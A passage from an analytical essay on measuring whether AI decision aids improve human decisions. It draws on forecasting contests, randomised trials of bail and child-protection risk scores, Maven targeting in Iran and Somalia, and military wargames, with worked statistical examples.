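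They did so sooner. By July 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters in accuracy. On questions taken from prediction markets and similar sites, a system from Cassi AI became the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast. As recently as April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* had called the superforecasters' lead on these questions commanding.

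Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts date from 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. The institute has to estimate statistically how the superforecasters would have done on newer questions. It accepts that these estimates become less reliable with time, and planned to collect new human forecasts in the autumn of 2026.

Another problem is that ForecastBench gives entrants the current market price, so a system could score well just by copying it. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) calculates that 442 entrants did worse than the price they had been given. Once the large number of entrants is taken into account, none demonstrably beat it, including Cassi AI's best system and the superforecasters. Matching superforecasters on market questions may therefore partly mean doing about as well as the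 market.

The forecasting site Metaculus runs a more direct contest, in which ten professional forecasters and many AI bots answer the same new questions. The professionals' forecasts are hidden from the bots. Metaculus picks a team of ten bots by their results on a separate set of questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's score against the professionals in each tournament:

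| Q3 2024 | Q4 2024 | Q1 2025 | Q2 2025 | Spring 2026 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −11.3 | −8.9 | −17.7 | −20.0 | −1.3 | −0.3 |

A score of 0 means the bots and the professionals tied. A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the outcome that occurred about 18% less probability than the professionals did, while at −0.3 the gap is a fraction of 1%. The summer difference could easily be due to chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot that season, down from nine in the spring.

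Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August 2026 a bot was leading the summer competition and bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

The best machines are now about as good as the best people at this kind of question, and much better than most people. Whether the best people could still improve the machines' forecasts depends on how much the two groups' errors differ. If two forecasters are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of r, averaging their forecasts multiplies the mean squared error by (1 + r)/2. With a correlation of 0.5, averaging would cut the error by a quarter. With a correlation of 0.96, the figure Byun and Wilder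 found for GPT-5 and human forecasters, it would cut the error by only 2%.

Neither Metaculus nor ForecastBench directly tests how machine help affects expert forecasters. Metaculus hides the bots' forecasts from the professionals, and the superforecasters on ForecastBench made their predictions two years before the current systems existed. For ordinary forecasters the evidence is less encouraging, since 33 of the 42 people who had AI in Ming's pilot were in groups that did worse than the AI alone.

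### What tournaments leave out

Tournament forecasters don't have to act on their forecasts. They can give a famine a 30% chance without deciding how much grain to send, and their scores measure accuracy but don't show whether the forecasts helped anyone make a better decision. They are also given the questions, and SAGE's forecasters could choose the ones they felt they knew something about, whereas an official may be surprised by an event that nobody had thought to ask about.

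Every question also needs an answer that can be looked up by a certain date. That suits prices, elections and refugee numbers, but not whether a government is losing its army's trust or whether an aid programme is working. Organisers can ask about something measurable instead, such as the number of desertions, but an official who relies on the forecast must then judge how closely desertions are related to trust.

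Officials often want to know what will happen if they do something. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists answering such conditional questions first among the challenges that remain now that AI matches top humans on traditional ones. These questions also run into the selective labels problem, because once a government has imposed sanctions, nobody can check a forecast of what would have happened without them. An aid could be very accurate about the policies governments usually choose and badly wrong about the alternatives without its record revealing this.

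*Operational Collective Intelligence of Humans and Machines* (Gurney, Morstatter and colleagues, 2024) proposes using systems like SAGE to help commanders anticipate an opponent, but treats their practical value as an open research question. SAGE's forecasters could all read the same news and had weeks or months to revise their estimates. In a military operation, soldiers in the field see things that headquarters can't, and headquarters has secret information it can't share with them. Combining their forecasts could make use of both kinds of information without either side revealing what it knows. But someone would have to write the questions, collect the answers and combine them before the situation changed, and there might not be time to do this for forecasts half an hour ahead, as in the RAID wargames.

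## Trials and observation of aids used in real decisions

Researchers can test whether a forecast improves real decisions by giving it to officials in randomly chosen cases and withholding it in the rest. A court and a child protection agency have taken part in such trials. Most of the public evidence on Maven, the AI system now in use at US and NATO headquarters, comes from exercises, official statements and journalists' investigations.

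### A judge with and without risk scores

In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge received the Public Safety Assessment's risk scores and its recommendation of cash bail or a signature bond in a randomly chosen half of bail hearings. Imai and colleagues published the first analysis of the trial in 2023. Ben-Michael and colleagues then reanalysed a slightly updated version of the data with a method that needs fewer assumptions. They used 1,891 cases, about 40% of those in the trial, and present the results as an illustration of the method, not as the trial's final findings.

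The researchers knew what the formula recommended in every case, including those where the judge didn't see it.

| | Judge without scores | Judge with scores |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and formula both chose signature | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Judge and formula both chose cash | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Judge chose signature, formula chose cash | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge chose cash, formula chose signature | 9.4% | 7.4% |

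Seeing the scores raised the judge's agreement with the formula from 69.9% to 75.5%. The standard error of the difference is 2 points, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. But the judge became stricter in some cases and more lenient in others, and the share of people who had to deposit cash hardly changed (25.2% without the scores and 25.6% with them).

### Outcomes that nobody sees

It is harder to tell whether the judge's decisions improved, because nobody learns what a detained person would have done if released (the selective labels problem).

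Suppose, with invented figures, that a judge decides 100 cases alone and another 100 with an aid.

| | Judge alone | Judge with aid |
|---|---|---|
| Released, no new crime | 56 | 63 |
| Released, new crime | 14 | 12 |
| Detained | 30 | 25 |

An error is either a release that leads to a crime or a needless detention. Without the aid, the judge made 14 bad releases and could have made anywhere from 0 to 30 needless detentions, for a total of 14 to 44 errors. The same reasoning gives 12 to 37 errors with the aid. Because these ranges overlap, they don't show whether the aid helped.

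Random assignment solves the problem. It makes the two groups of defendants alike, apart from chance, so the same number in each would have committed a crime if the judge had released everyone. Let x be the number of such people among the 30 whom the judge detained without the aid. The total is then 14 + x in both groups, and the 25 people detained with the aid must include x + 2 of them. The errors are

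without the aid: 14 + (30 − x) = 44 − x

with the aid: 12 + (25 − x − 2) = 35 − x.

The aid prevents nine errors in every 100 cases whatever x is, although nobody knows how many errors the judge made in either group. A court could not reason this way if it compared this year's cases with last year's, because the defendants might differ between the two years. The method also assumes that the aid affects defendants only through the judge's decision. It would fail if, for example, the judge told defendants their scores and this changed how they behaved.

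Selective labels can mislead the people who build a score as well. Suppose a judge detains defendants who make threats in court, and the written record doesn't mention the threats. Software trained on the released defendants will base its predictions on how calm people behave, so it will underestimate the risk from defendants with the same record who made threats.

In Dane County, the scores made no significant difference to the judge's errors, whether the researchers counted missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. One reason may be that the scores changed few decisions, which limits how much even excellent advice could help. The same judge also decided cases with and without scores, and may have learned from the scores how to weigh age and criminal record in the cases without them. The measured benefit would then be smaller than the real one.

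### The formula without the judge

No defendant in the trial had bail set by the formula alone, so the researchers could only work out a range for how well it would have done. Suppose a formula would detain ten people whom the judge released, two of whom went on to commit a crime, and would release five people whom the judge detained. For the ten, the formula makes eight needless detentions and avoids two bad releases, a net increase of six errors. For the other five, it could make between five fewer errors than the judge and five more, depending on how many of them would have committed a crime. Overall, the formula makes between 1 and 11 more errors than the judge, so the range is wide but still shows that the judge does better.

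Ben-Michael and colleagues found that following the formula would have led to unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge's decisions did. The same was true of following Llama 3, a language model now well behind the best, when they gave it the facts that the formula uses.

Much of this result depends on the threshold at which the formula recommends cash instead of a signature. It recommended cash in 36% of cases, but only about 5% of cases led to a new violent crime, so most of those recommendations had to count as needless for that outcome. By the same measure, releasing everyone on a signature would probably also have scored better than the judge, who demanded cash in about 25% of cases. A higher threshold with the same scores would have produced fewer needless demands. The trial is therefore stronger evidence against this formula than against risk scores in general.

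The comparison also depends on how bad each error is. For violent crime, the judge clearly does better than the formula if needless cash bail counts at least 0.35 times as much as a bad release. If a violent crime is considered more than about three times as bad as needless bail, the data are inconclusive.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for the best way to use the scores and found that a court should show them to the judge only when the risks are unusually high. Even this, they found, would reduce errors by only about one percentage point. Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviews research on AI in the criminal courts and similarly concludes that such aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

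### A risk score for child protection

A trial in a large Colorado county had a more encouraging result. Teams of about five social workers there meet each weekday morning to discuss new reports of child abuse and neglect and decide which families an investigator should visit. They have minutes for each family and choose a visit for about 30%.

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) tested a score from 1 to 20 that estimates how likely a child is to enter foster care within two years. The chance is below 0.5% for a score of 1 and 48% for a score of 20. The score is based on past records, not the new allegation, and child welfare workers could have looked up nearly all of those records themselves. They did not have to consult the score or follow it, but their notes mention it in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

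The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children. Grimon and Mills randomly assigned households to have the score available or not, and a family kept its assignment if someone reported it again. In a trial of a similar tool elsewhere, Fitzpatrick and colleagues had randomised by team and day. Under that design, families with many reports were likely to have the score available eventually, so long-term results are difficult to compare.

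Grimon and Mills measured harm to the children using statewide hospital records, so the results did not depend on the social workers' account of how the children were doing.

| Hospital visits after the decision | Average per child without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| High priority | 0.543 | −13% | .112 |
| Injury | 0.166 | −21% | .068 |
| Avoidable emergency | 0.137 | −12% | .335 |
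| Substance exposure | 0.079 | −44% | .063 |
| Intentional injury | 0.015 | −34% | .142 |
| Confirmed maltreatment | 0.012 | −16% | .585 |

All six figures fell, but no single fall was statistically significant at the .05 level. An index that gives the six equal weight fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = .046). Grimon and Mills had registered the six outcomes in advance but chose how to combine them later. Other ways of combining them also showed less harm, though the weakest result had a p-value of .100.

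The 21% fall in injuries is the figure people are most likely to quote, but it is very uncertain, since the data are compatible with anything from a 43% fall to a 2% rise. It is also large for a tool that only affects who gets a visit. If the score changed the decision for one child in ten (an invented figure), each changed decision would have to prevent about 0.34 injury admissions, twice the average number per child in the trial. This could happen if the changes mainly helped a few children in great danger. The share of children in the worst 1% of the harm index did fall by 60%, although Grimon and Mills had not planned that test either. The tool probably does reduce injuries, but by less than 21%.

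### How the score may have helped

When the workers had the score, they seem to have become better at choosing which children to investigate within each level of risk. They did not investigate more families overall, or high-scoring children more often. Children they decided not to investigate later suffered less harm when the score was available, which suggests that the workers were leaving out the right families. With the score, investigators who visited found injuries on about 11% of children, compared with 6% without it.

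Grimon and Mills think that the score saved the workers from piecing together a family's history and left them more time to consider the new allegation. The teams' notes partly support this. With the score, teams were about four percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and the increase was similar for words about time, such as "new" or "prior". The benefits were also concentrated in difficult cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes. But the score may just have reminded people to think about a family's past, in which case a printed checklist might have had some of the same effect.

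A high score also does not always justify a visit. The score forecasts how much danger a child is in, but workers need to know how much a visit would reduce that danger. Almost a third of the children with the highest score had already had an investigation in the previous year, and another investigation might have added little. A child with a low score but a new, violent adult in the home might benefit much more from a visit.

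Grimon and Mills estimate that workers with the score did better than the score would have done alone. If so, this is a case of complementarity outside the laboratory. But they had to calculate how the score would have done alone, because the law and practical obstacles ruled out a group in which the software decided. Some other findings have changed between versions of the paper. An earlier draft reported a highly significant reduction in differences between social groups, but that result came from a statistical software error. The corrected estimates still point to smaller differences but are not significant.

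The child protection trial had hundreds of workers deciding in teams, while the bail trial had one judge, and either difference could help explain the results. Ben-Michael and colleagues also measured whether the judge correctly sorted people by what they would do if released, while Grimon and Mills measured whether children came to less harm. If Grimon and Mills had checked only whether social workers followed the score more closely, they would have found no effect and might have dismissed the tool.

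### Maven and the staff of 2,000

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to use AI on drone video. Its main product, the Maven Smart System, comes from the software company Palantir. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, explains that the system puts video, satellite images, radar and other reports on a single map. Image-recognition software draws a yellow box around each possible target, and the system then ranks the weapons that could strike it by time, distance and fuel. Maven mainly helps users see what is there now and decide what to do about it, so it forecasts less than RAID did. It is still one of the few systems of its kind that armed forces use in war on a large scale.

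The best-known claim about Maven is that it lets 20 people do the work of 2,000. The claim seems to come from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the system in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. According to Probasco, the corps showed that a targeting cell of about 20 people could match the performance of the cell used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members".

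Probasco's team interviewed people involved in the project and attended one exercise. The study was about how the corps managed to build the software, and it omits details of the system's performance. It does not define "match", which could mean targets per hour, accuracy or something else. No group did the same exercise without Maven. The exercises end with units firing live rounds at practice targets, whereas the 2003 staff were fighting a war. Sensors, communications and weapons also improved over those 20 years, so some of the saving would have happened without Maven.

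The two staff numbers may not be comparable, because the 20 are the people in the cell, while the 2,000 could include people who supported the earlier cell from elsewhere. The corps also had outside support, from at least 21 companies that helped develop the software. A later report from CSET, the centre that published Probasco's study, describes a 20-person team doing what had required a team of 2,000, without this distinction. Maven may well save a great deal of labour, but the ratio of 100 to 1 does not measure how much. A better test would give two staffs the same exercise, one with Maven and one without, and count everyone who contributed.

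Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025) reported that NATO had bought its own version of Maven that year. According to NATO (2026), the system reached "full technical operational capability" on 22 June 2026, after a year of tests that included several exercises. This means that the software works and meets NATO's requirements, but it does not show that commanders who use it make better decisions. AFCEA's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability* reports more than 10,000 users, which measures how widely NATO has adopted Maven, not how much it has benefited. Vice Admiral James Morley, deputy commander of one of NATO's headquarters, was more cautious in March, telling Janes that "we are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us".

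### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February 2026. Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reported that US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, confirmed that US forces used advanced AI tools but did not name them, according to DefenseScoop. CSIS identifies Maven as one of the tools, and RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, reports that Maven included Anthropic's language model Claude.

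CSIS calls the 1,000 targets a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. That is hard to reconcile with Cooper's own statement that the attack was nearly double the scale of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. The tenfold figure may refer to how fast staff can process targets rather than how many the forces can hit. The number hit also depends on the aircraft and missiles available and on how many targets planners prepared before the war. The later figures are consistent with a large stock of prepared targets. *AI at war in Iran* (Harding, 2026) reports 5,500 strikes in the first 11 days, or 500 a day. *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* (Vision of Humanity) puts the total at over 13,000 by 9 April, so the average over the next 30 days was about 250 a day.

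None of these figures shows how many of the targets were the right ones.

### Whether people can check the targets

*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told the US Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions that AI supports. The armed forces respond that people do make the decisions. Cooper said in March that humans will always decide what to shoot and when, and that AI does in seconds work that used to take hours or days. Captain Timothy Hawkins, a spokesman for Central Command, said in a Bloomberg story republished by Jewish World Review that AI does the first screening of incoming data, which lets analysts concentrate on verification.

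Both sides could be right. A person can approve every strike and still lack the time or information to notice a mistake. The air traffic controllers were in that position when their software failed to warn them of a conflict. It matters how much of the time was saved on gathering data and how much on thinking about it.

CSIS quotes Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first led Project Maven, as saying that before Maven, analysts spent 97% of their time getting data together and 3% analysing it. If a target used to take 100 minutes, a tenfold increase in speed would reduce this to ten and still leave the analysts their three minutes of analysis. But an unnamed official, also cited by CSIS, credits language models with a further fivefold increase. If the two multiply, each target takes two minutes, which is less than the analysis alone used to take. Cukor's percentages are surely approximate,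 but the calculation shows why Hawkins's account is believable for a moderate increase in speed and much less so for an extreme one.

The time available to review each target also depends on the number of reviewers. With 20 people on duty around the clock, 1,000 targets a day would leave 29 minutes of staff time for each. Army leaders told Probasco's team that they hoped to make 1,000 good decisions in an hour, including decisions not to strike. At that rate, the same 20 people would have 72 seconds of staff time for each decision. The published counts from Iran don't include the number of reviewers, the time they spent on each target or how many targets they rejected. A rejection rate near zero would be a warning sign unless the software was almost perfect.

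*Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, argues that reports about Iran have misunderstood the role of AI, and that the deeper question is how fast armed forces are giving up deliberation for speed. Some officers expect people to play a smaller part. Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, who leads AI for NATO's Maven task force, told AFCEA that machines must pass data directly to one another and that people should be involved only when necessary, but should still be able to change the course of a battle that is going badly.

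The most serious allegation concerns the bombing of a school in southern Iran, which killed more than 170 people, most of them children, according to an Al Jazeera report republished by the Grenada Chronicle. The report also described growing calls for an independent investigation. The deaths alone do not show that AI had any part in choosing the target. People may have made the mistake without it, or the software may have passed on an error in older records that a quick human check then missed. Only an investigation with access to the targeting records could distinguish between these possibilities.

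Selective labels also make it hard to learn from ordinary strikes. Nobody can observe whether the people in a destroyed vehicle would have attacked, and reviewers who wrongly reject a target may never find out. Unlike the researchers in Dane County, analysts cannot solve this problem by comparing randomly chosen groups, because Central Command has not described any strikes that it planned without the software.

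### Before and after Maven in Somalia

When there is no comparison group, investigators often compare the periods before and after a system arrives. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation published by the monitoring group Airwars with The Intercept, did this for US operations in Somalia, where Maven's software arrived in December 2017. It found that civilian harm rose after that date and found no evidence that Maven had reduced it.

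This is a reason to doubt claims that Maven made strikes safer, but it does not show that Maven caused the increase. The number of strikes the software supported is still secret, and the total number of strikes and their locations could also have changed at the same time. Suppose, with invented figures, that strikes doubled and civilian deaths rose by half. Deaths per strike would then have fallen by a quarter, so Maven's critics and defenders could both cite accurate figures to support their case.

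Shabibi also describes an attack on three farm workers during the US special forces raid on the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria, in October 2019. The men were driving nearby. According to Shabibi, who draws on Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, the software detected their vehicle after people had missed it, and the ground commander then called in the attack. It killed two of the men, and the third, Barakat, lost an arm. The US military rejected Barakat's claim, and the Pentagon has never released the results of a second review.

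If this account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was to treat that vehicle as a threat. A detector that finds more vehicles gives a commander more chances to make that mistake, and designers who tested only the detector's accuracy would not notice. We can't tell from this case what would have happened without Maven. The helicopters might never have seen the men, or might have seen them later and fired anyway.

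Observation is also better than a trial for studying rare disasters. If a system causes one terrible mistake in every 1,000 strikes, there is about a 61% chance that a trial of 500 strikes will include none. A campaign of 13,000 strikes would include about 13, and investigators with access could examine each one. A trial can show whether common outcomes improve, such as children's hospital visits, where no single case could reveal that a score had prevented an injury.

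Trials of new software also tend to end just as people get used to it. When the Colorado trial finished, the county made the score available for every child, so no comparison group remained to show whether the benefit lasted. NATO has had a chance to avoid this problem because it installed Maven in one headquarters after another. The headquarters at Brunssum in the Netherlands already had it in March 2026, while the one at Norfolk, Virginia, was due to receive it in April or May. If NATO had chosen the order at random and given each headquarters the same exercise before and after, it could have measured Maven's effect on plans and decisions without withholding it from anyone for long.

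## Why aided and unaided decisions are hard to compare

Random assignment alone would not have been enough to measure Maven's effect, because NATO has so few headquarters that a difference between them could easily be luck. The RAID wargames also provided few comparisons. In the second experiment, commanders averaged 75.5 with the software and 72.3 with a staff over nine pairs of games. Ownby and Kott write in their introduction that there is statistically significant evidence that RAID's predictions were as effective as the staff's, and on average more effective. But in their results they put the significance at 81%, and researchers usually require at least 95%.

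A short calculation roughly reproduces the 81%. Ownby and Kott give a standard deviation of 10 points without explaining whether it describes the scores or the differences within pairs. If it describes the differences, then

t = 3.2 / (10/√9) = 0.96.

If the software and the staff were equally good, chance would produce a value at least this high about 18% of the time (a one-sided p-value of .18). Subtracting that from 100% gives 82%, which is close to 81%. The first reading fits better, because if the 10 points described the scores, an ordinary comparison of two groups would give about 75%.

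The first experiment is stronger evidence. RAID's average lead was only 2.8 points, but it varied less from pair to pair, with a standard deviation of 5.2, which gives a p-value of .07. Across all 18 pairs, the average lead was 3.0 points, with a p-value of about .06 and a 95% confidence interval from −0.9 to 6.8. Counting wins is a cruder test because it ignores their size. RAID won 11 of the 18 pairs, and luck would produce at least that many wins about 24% of the time. It needed 13 to reach the usual threshold of .05. RAID probably had a small advantage, but these games don't establish it.

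Even .06 may be too favourable to RAID. Several pairs probably had the same commander, so one person's liking for the software could have counted more than once. If the experimenters had discarded three pairs and the staff had won all three, RAID's record with those pairs included would have been 11 wins in 21, about what chance would produce, though nothing suggests that the scores influenced which pairs they discarded.

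To have an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of 3.2 points with a standard deviation of 10, DARPA would have needed about 80 pairs, or 320 hours of play, at the usual significance threshold of .05. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a stricter threshold of .005 for new claims about AI's effects, because early studies set precedents for a young field. The stricter threshold would require more than 130 pairs. More consistent games would reduce the number needed. If the lead varied as little as in the first experiment, 25 pairs would be enough at the .05 threshold.

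*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that studies of this kind should describe how AI changes what people do rather than seek statistical power. In its trial runs, for example, the AI confused volunteers by inventing details of the laboratory equipment. A designer would learn more from that than from a p-value based on nine pairs. But the argument holds only if nobody needs a yes-or-no answer, and DARPA needed one because the scores helped it decide whether to continue the programme.

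### When the scores are about the same

Kott and colleagues conclude that CADET made planning much faster "without loss of quality", because its plans averaged 4.2 and the officers' plans 4.4, a difference that was not statistically significant. With about 18 grades on each side and a standard deviation of 2, the standard error of the difference is

2 × √(1/18 + 1/18) = 0.67,

so the 95% confidence interval extends about 1.3 points either side of the gap. CADET's plans could really have been 1.5 points worse than the officers' or 1.1 points better. Since the plans averaged little more than 4, a loss of 1.5 points would be serious.

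A non-significant result can mean that there is no difference worth caring about, or that the study was too small to find one. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, recommend equivalence testing to tell these apart. Researchers first choose a margin, the largest difference they would ignore. If they can then rule out a difference larger than the margin in either direction, they may call aided and unaided decisions equivalent for practical purposes. This amounts to checking that the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within the margin. US drug regulators use such a rule for bioequivalence, where the interval for the ratio of the two drugs must lie between 0.80 and 1.25. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, provides a spreadsheet for the calculation.

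Anyone can establish equivalence by choosing a wide enough margin. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, advises setting the margin before seeing the data and basing it on something practical. The guide also uses a stricter 95% interval.

For CADET, the 90% interval runs from about −1.3 to +0.9, so the plans can't be called equivalent within a margin of one point. That margin is already generous, since tidier spelling and terminology seemed to raise grades by about as much. To have a good chance of showing equivalence within one point, the experimenters would have needed about 70 grades on each side, or 35 judges. To show it within half a point, they would have needed nearly 140 judges.

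RAID does better on this kind of test, which statisticians call a non-inferiority test, than on the ordinary one. DARPA would have counted a draw as success, so RAID only had to avoid doing worse than the staff by more than the margin. The 90% interval for the difference in score across all 18 pairs runs from −0.2 to 6.2, so RAID would have passed if DARPA had decided in advance to ignore a shortfall of up to two points. The games are fairly good evidence that commanders did about as well with RAID as with the staff, and weak evidence that they did better. The first conclusion would be more convincing if DARPA had chosen a margin beforehand.

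### The people in the comparison

The same software can look like a small or a huge improvement, depending on the baseline. In an invented example, an experienced commander scores 75 with the software.

| Baseline | Score | Apparent gain | Use to a buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same commander with four experts | 72 | 3 | Shows whether the software could replace the experts |
| The same commander alone | 60 | 15 | Shows whether to give it to commanders without a staff |
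| A novice alone | 45 | 30 | Limited, because the people differ too |
| A headquarters of ten years ago | 40 | 35 | Limited, because sensors, weapons and training differ too |

The comparison of Maven with the 2003 staff is of the last kind. To find out whether the software helps novices, an experimenter would have to give it to some novices and withhold it from others.

Readers can judge a human baseline only if they know who took part. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reporting tests of whether AI could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Under this standard, a developer who compares a model with people should describe how it recruited them, how well they did, how it got them to perform, and how their test differed from the model's. They also note that some reports claim scores above the human average without defining how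 expert the humans were. The 48% for human planners in the Air Force's DASH experiment is hard to interpret without such details.

The aided and unaided groups can also have different equipment. In the RAID games, the staff shared its work with the commander on an electronic whiteboard, while the software could present its forecasts as two- or three-dimensional animations. Ownby and Kott report that the three-dimensional view helped commanders understand who could see whom on the uneven ground. The staff might have scored higher if its forecasts had appeared in the same view, so the graphics could explain some of RAID's lead. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends giving both groups the same interface, with the AI features switched off for the control group.

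As AI becomes common, it becomes harder to find people who work without it. For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run randomised trials of AI use, who described models that change quickly and users whose ordinary way of working is changing as well. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI, had trouble with selection when it repeated a trial with software developers. Returning developers finished tasks an estimated 18% faster with AI, and newly recruited developers 4% faster, but both confidence intervals included no effect. METR believes the true benefit could be much larger for the developers and tasks missing from the trial because of selection. Someone who relies on AI has good reason to avoid an experiment that may take it away. A future trial with officers who have used AI throughout their careers could have the same difficulty,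 and those who agreed to work without it might be badly out of practice.

### What the experimenters count

In a close contest, the winner can depend on how the experimenters weight the parts of a combined score such as RAID's. Suppose a commander with software scores 90 for progress and 60 for avoiding losses, while a commander with a staff scores 80 and 75. If progress counts for 70% of the total, the commander with software wins by 81 to 78.5. If the two parts count equally, the commander with a staff wins by 77.5 to 75. The two commanders tie when progress counts for 60%, and two reasonable officers could easily disagree about whether it should count for more or less than that.

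Ownby and Kott don't say whether they set RAID's weights before the games began. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises researchers to register the weights in advance and justify them. This prevents researchers from choosing weights that favour a particular side, but readers may still disagree with the weights. If the experimenters published each component separately, readers could apply their own weights. The experimenters could also report how much the weights would have to change for the other side to win.

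Counting outputs avoids the problem of weights, but a program can raise its count by listing slight variations of one idea. The COMPOEX evaluators counted a plan's possible effects, and the Air Force counted plans. Expert judges may instead penalise quantity, as some judges of CADET did when they objected to the length of its plans. Neither a high count nor an objection to length shows whether a plan would have worked.

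*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that speed, too, may be a poor measure of what people can do, and that AI can raise scores by making answers longer or more fluent. An evaluator can guard against this by setting a standard for plans and measuring how long a person takes to get one that meets it, including the time spent checking and correcting.

Users' opinions are the easiest evidence to collect, but they can be badly wrong. *Experienced software developers assumed AI would save them a chunk of time* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that in one experiment with early-2025 tools, the developers' tasks took 20% longer with AI. The RAID commanders' belief that they did better with the software is therefore weak support for the scores. Their opinions are better evidence of whether they would use the software, which matters because an aid can help only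 if commanders use it.

### Following the software or choosing to

An experiment can test how well people and software work together by letting users ignore the software. If users must follow it, the experiment mainly tests the software. Players in the ship-steering experiment by Patton and colleagues were free to ignore the software, and their accuracy rose by about 25 percentage points. If they had been required to follow it, as RAID's commanders were, their accuracy would have matched the software's own 87% and the apparent benefit would have been 37 points.

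The rule may also have made RAID's forecasts more accurate. They depended on the commander making roughly the moves that RAID suggested, and the rule largely ensured this. Without the rule, RAID's accuracy advantage over the staff might have been smaller.

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, argue that researchers too often test AI only on its own. They cite work by Bansal and colleagues in which making the AI as accurate as possible could make the human-AI team less effective, because people struggle to predict how a very complex model will behave. They propose testing the AI alone first, then with simulated users, and finally with real people before anyone relies on it. Simulated users are cheap but, as Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge, probably show less bias and fatigue than real ones. Bias and fatigue might determine whether an aid helps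 in a command post at night.

When people are free to choose, many will not use the aid, and some in the control group may find a way to use one anyway. Suppose an army randomly gives software to half of its commanders. Of those who receive it, 60% use it, and 10% of the others borrow a copy. The first group averages 73 points and the second 70. The effect of issuing the software is 3 points. If issuing it affects scores only by leading more people to use it, the effect on those who use it because they were issued it is

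3 / (0.60 − 0.10) = 6 points.

If the army issues the software in the same way again, it should expect 3 points. Given the 6, training or a better design could be worthwhile if it persuaded more people to use the software. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends treating the first figure as the main result and the second as a check. Simply comparing users with non-users would be a mistake, because commanders who choose to use new software may already be better or worse than the rest.

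### Forecasts that change what they predict

The enemy team that RAID labelled cowardly never attacked the commander's flank. This was a fair test of the forecast because the commander had not reinforced the flank, so reinforcements could not have deterred an attack. If RAID had predicted an attack, the commander would probably have reinforced the flank, and the lack of an attack would then have shown little about whether the forecast was right.

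A good warning system can therefore have a bad record. Suppose it gives 20 warnings, and an attack would have followed 16 of them if the commander had done nothing. The commander responds to all 20 and deters 12 attacks. Only four attacks take place, so 80% of the warnings appear to have been false alarms, although only 20% were. An officer who judged the system by this record might stop responding to its warnings.

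Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace the scientific study of this problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would change people's behavior and so make itself wrong. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a public forecast can still come true. If the outcome changes with the forecast without sudden jumps, at least one forecast must match the outcome it causes.

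Let f be the forecast probability of an attack and y the share of nights on which the enemy attacks. The commander prepares more heavily when f is higher. The preparations deter one enemy, so y = 0.8 − 0.6f. They make another feel threatened and attack more often, so y = 0.2 + 0.6f. If the forecast is 50%, both enemies attack on half the nights, as forecast.

| Enemy | Attacks per 100 nights without preparations | Attacks per 100 nights after a forecast of 50% |
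|---|---|---|
| Deterred by preparations | 80 | 50 |
| Provoked by preparations | 20 | 50 |

The two forecasts have equally good records. But acting on the first prevented 30 attacks and acting on the second caused 30, so accuracy alone cannot show whether a forecast has helped the people who act on it.

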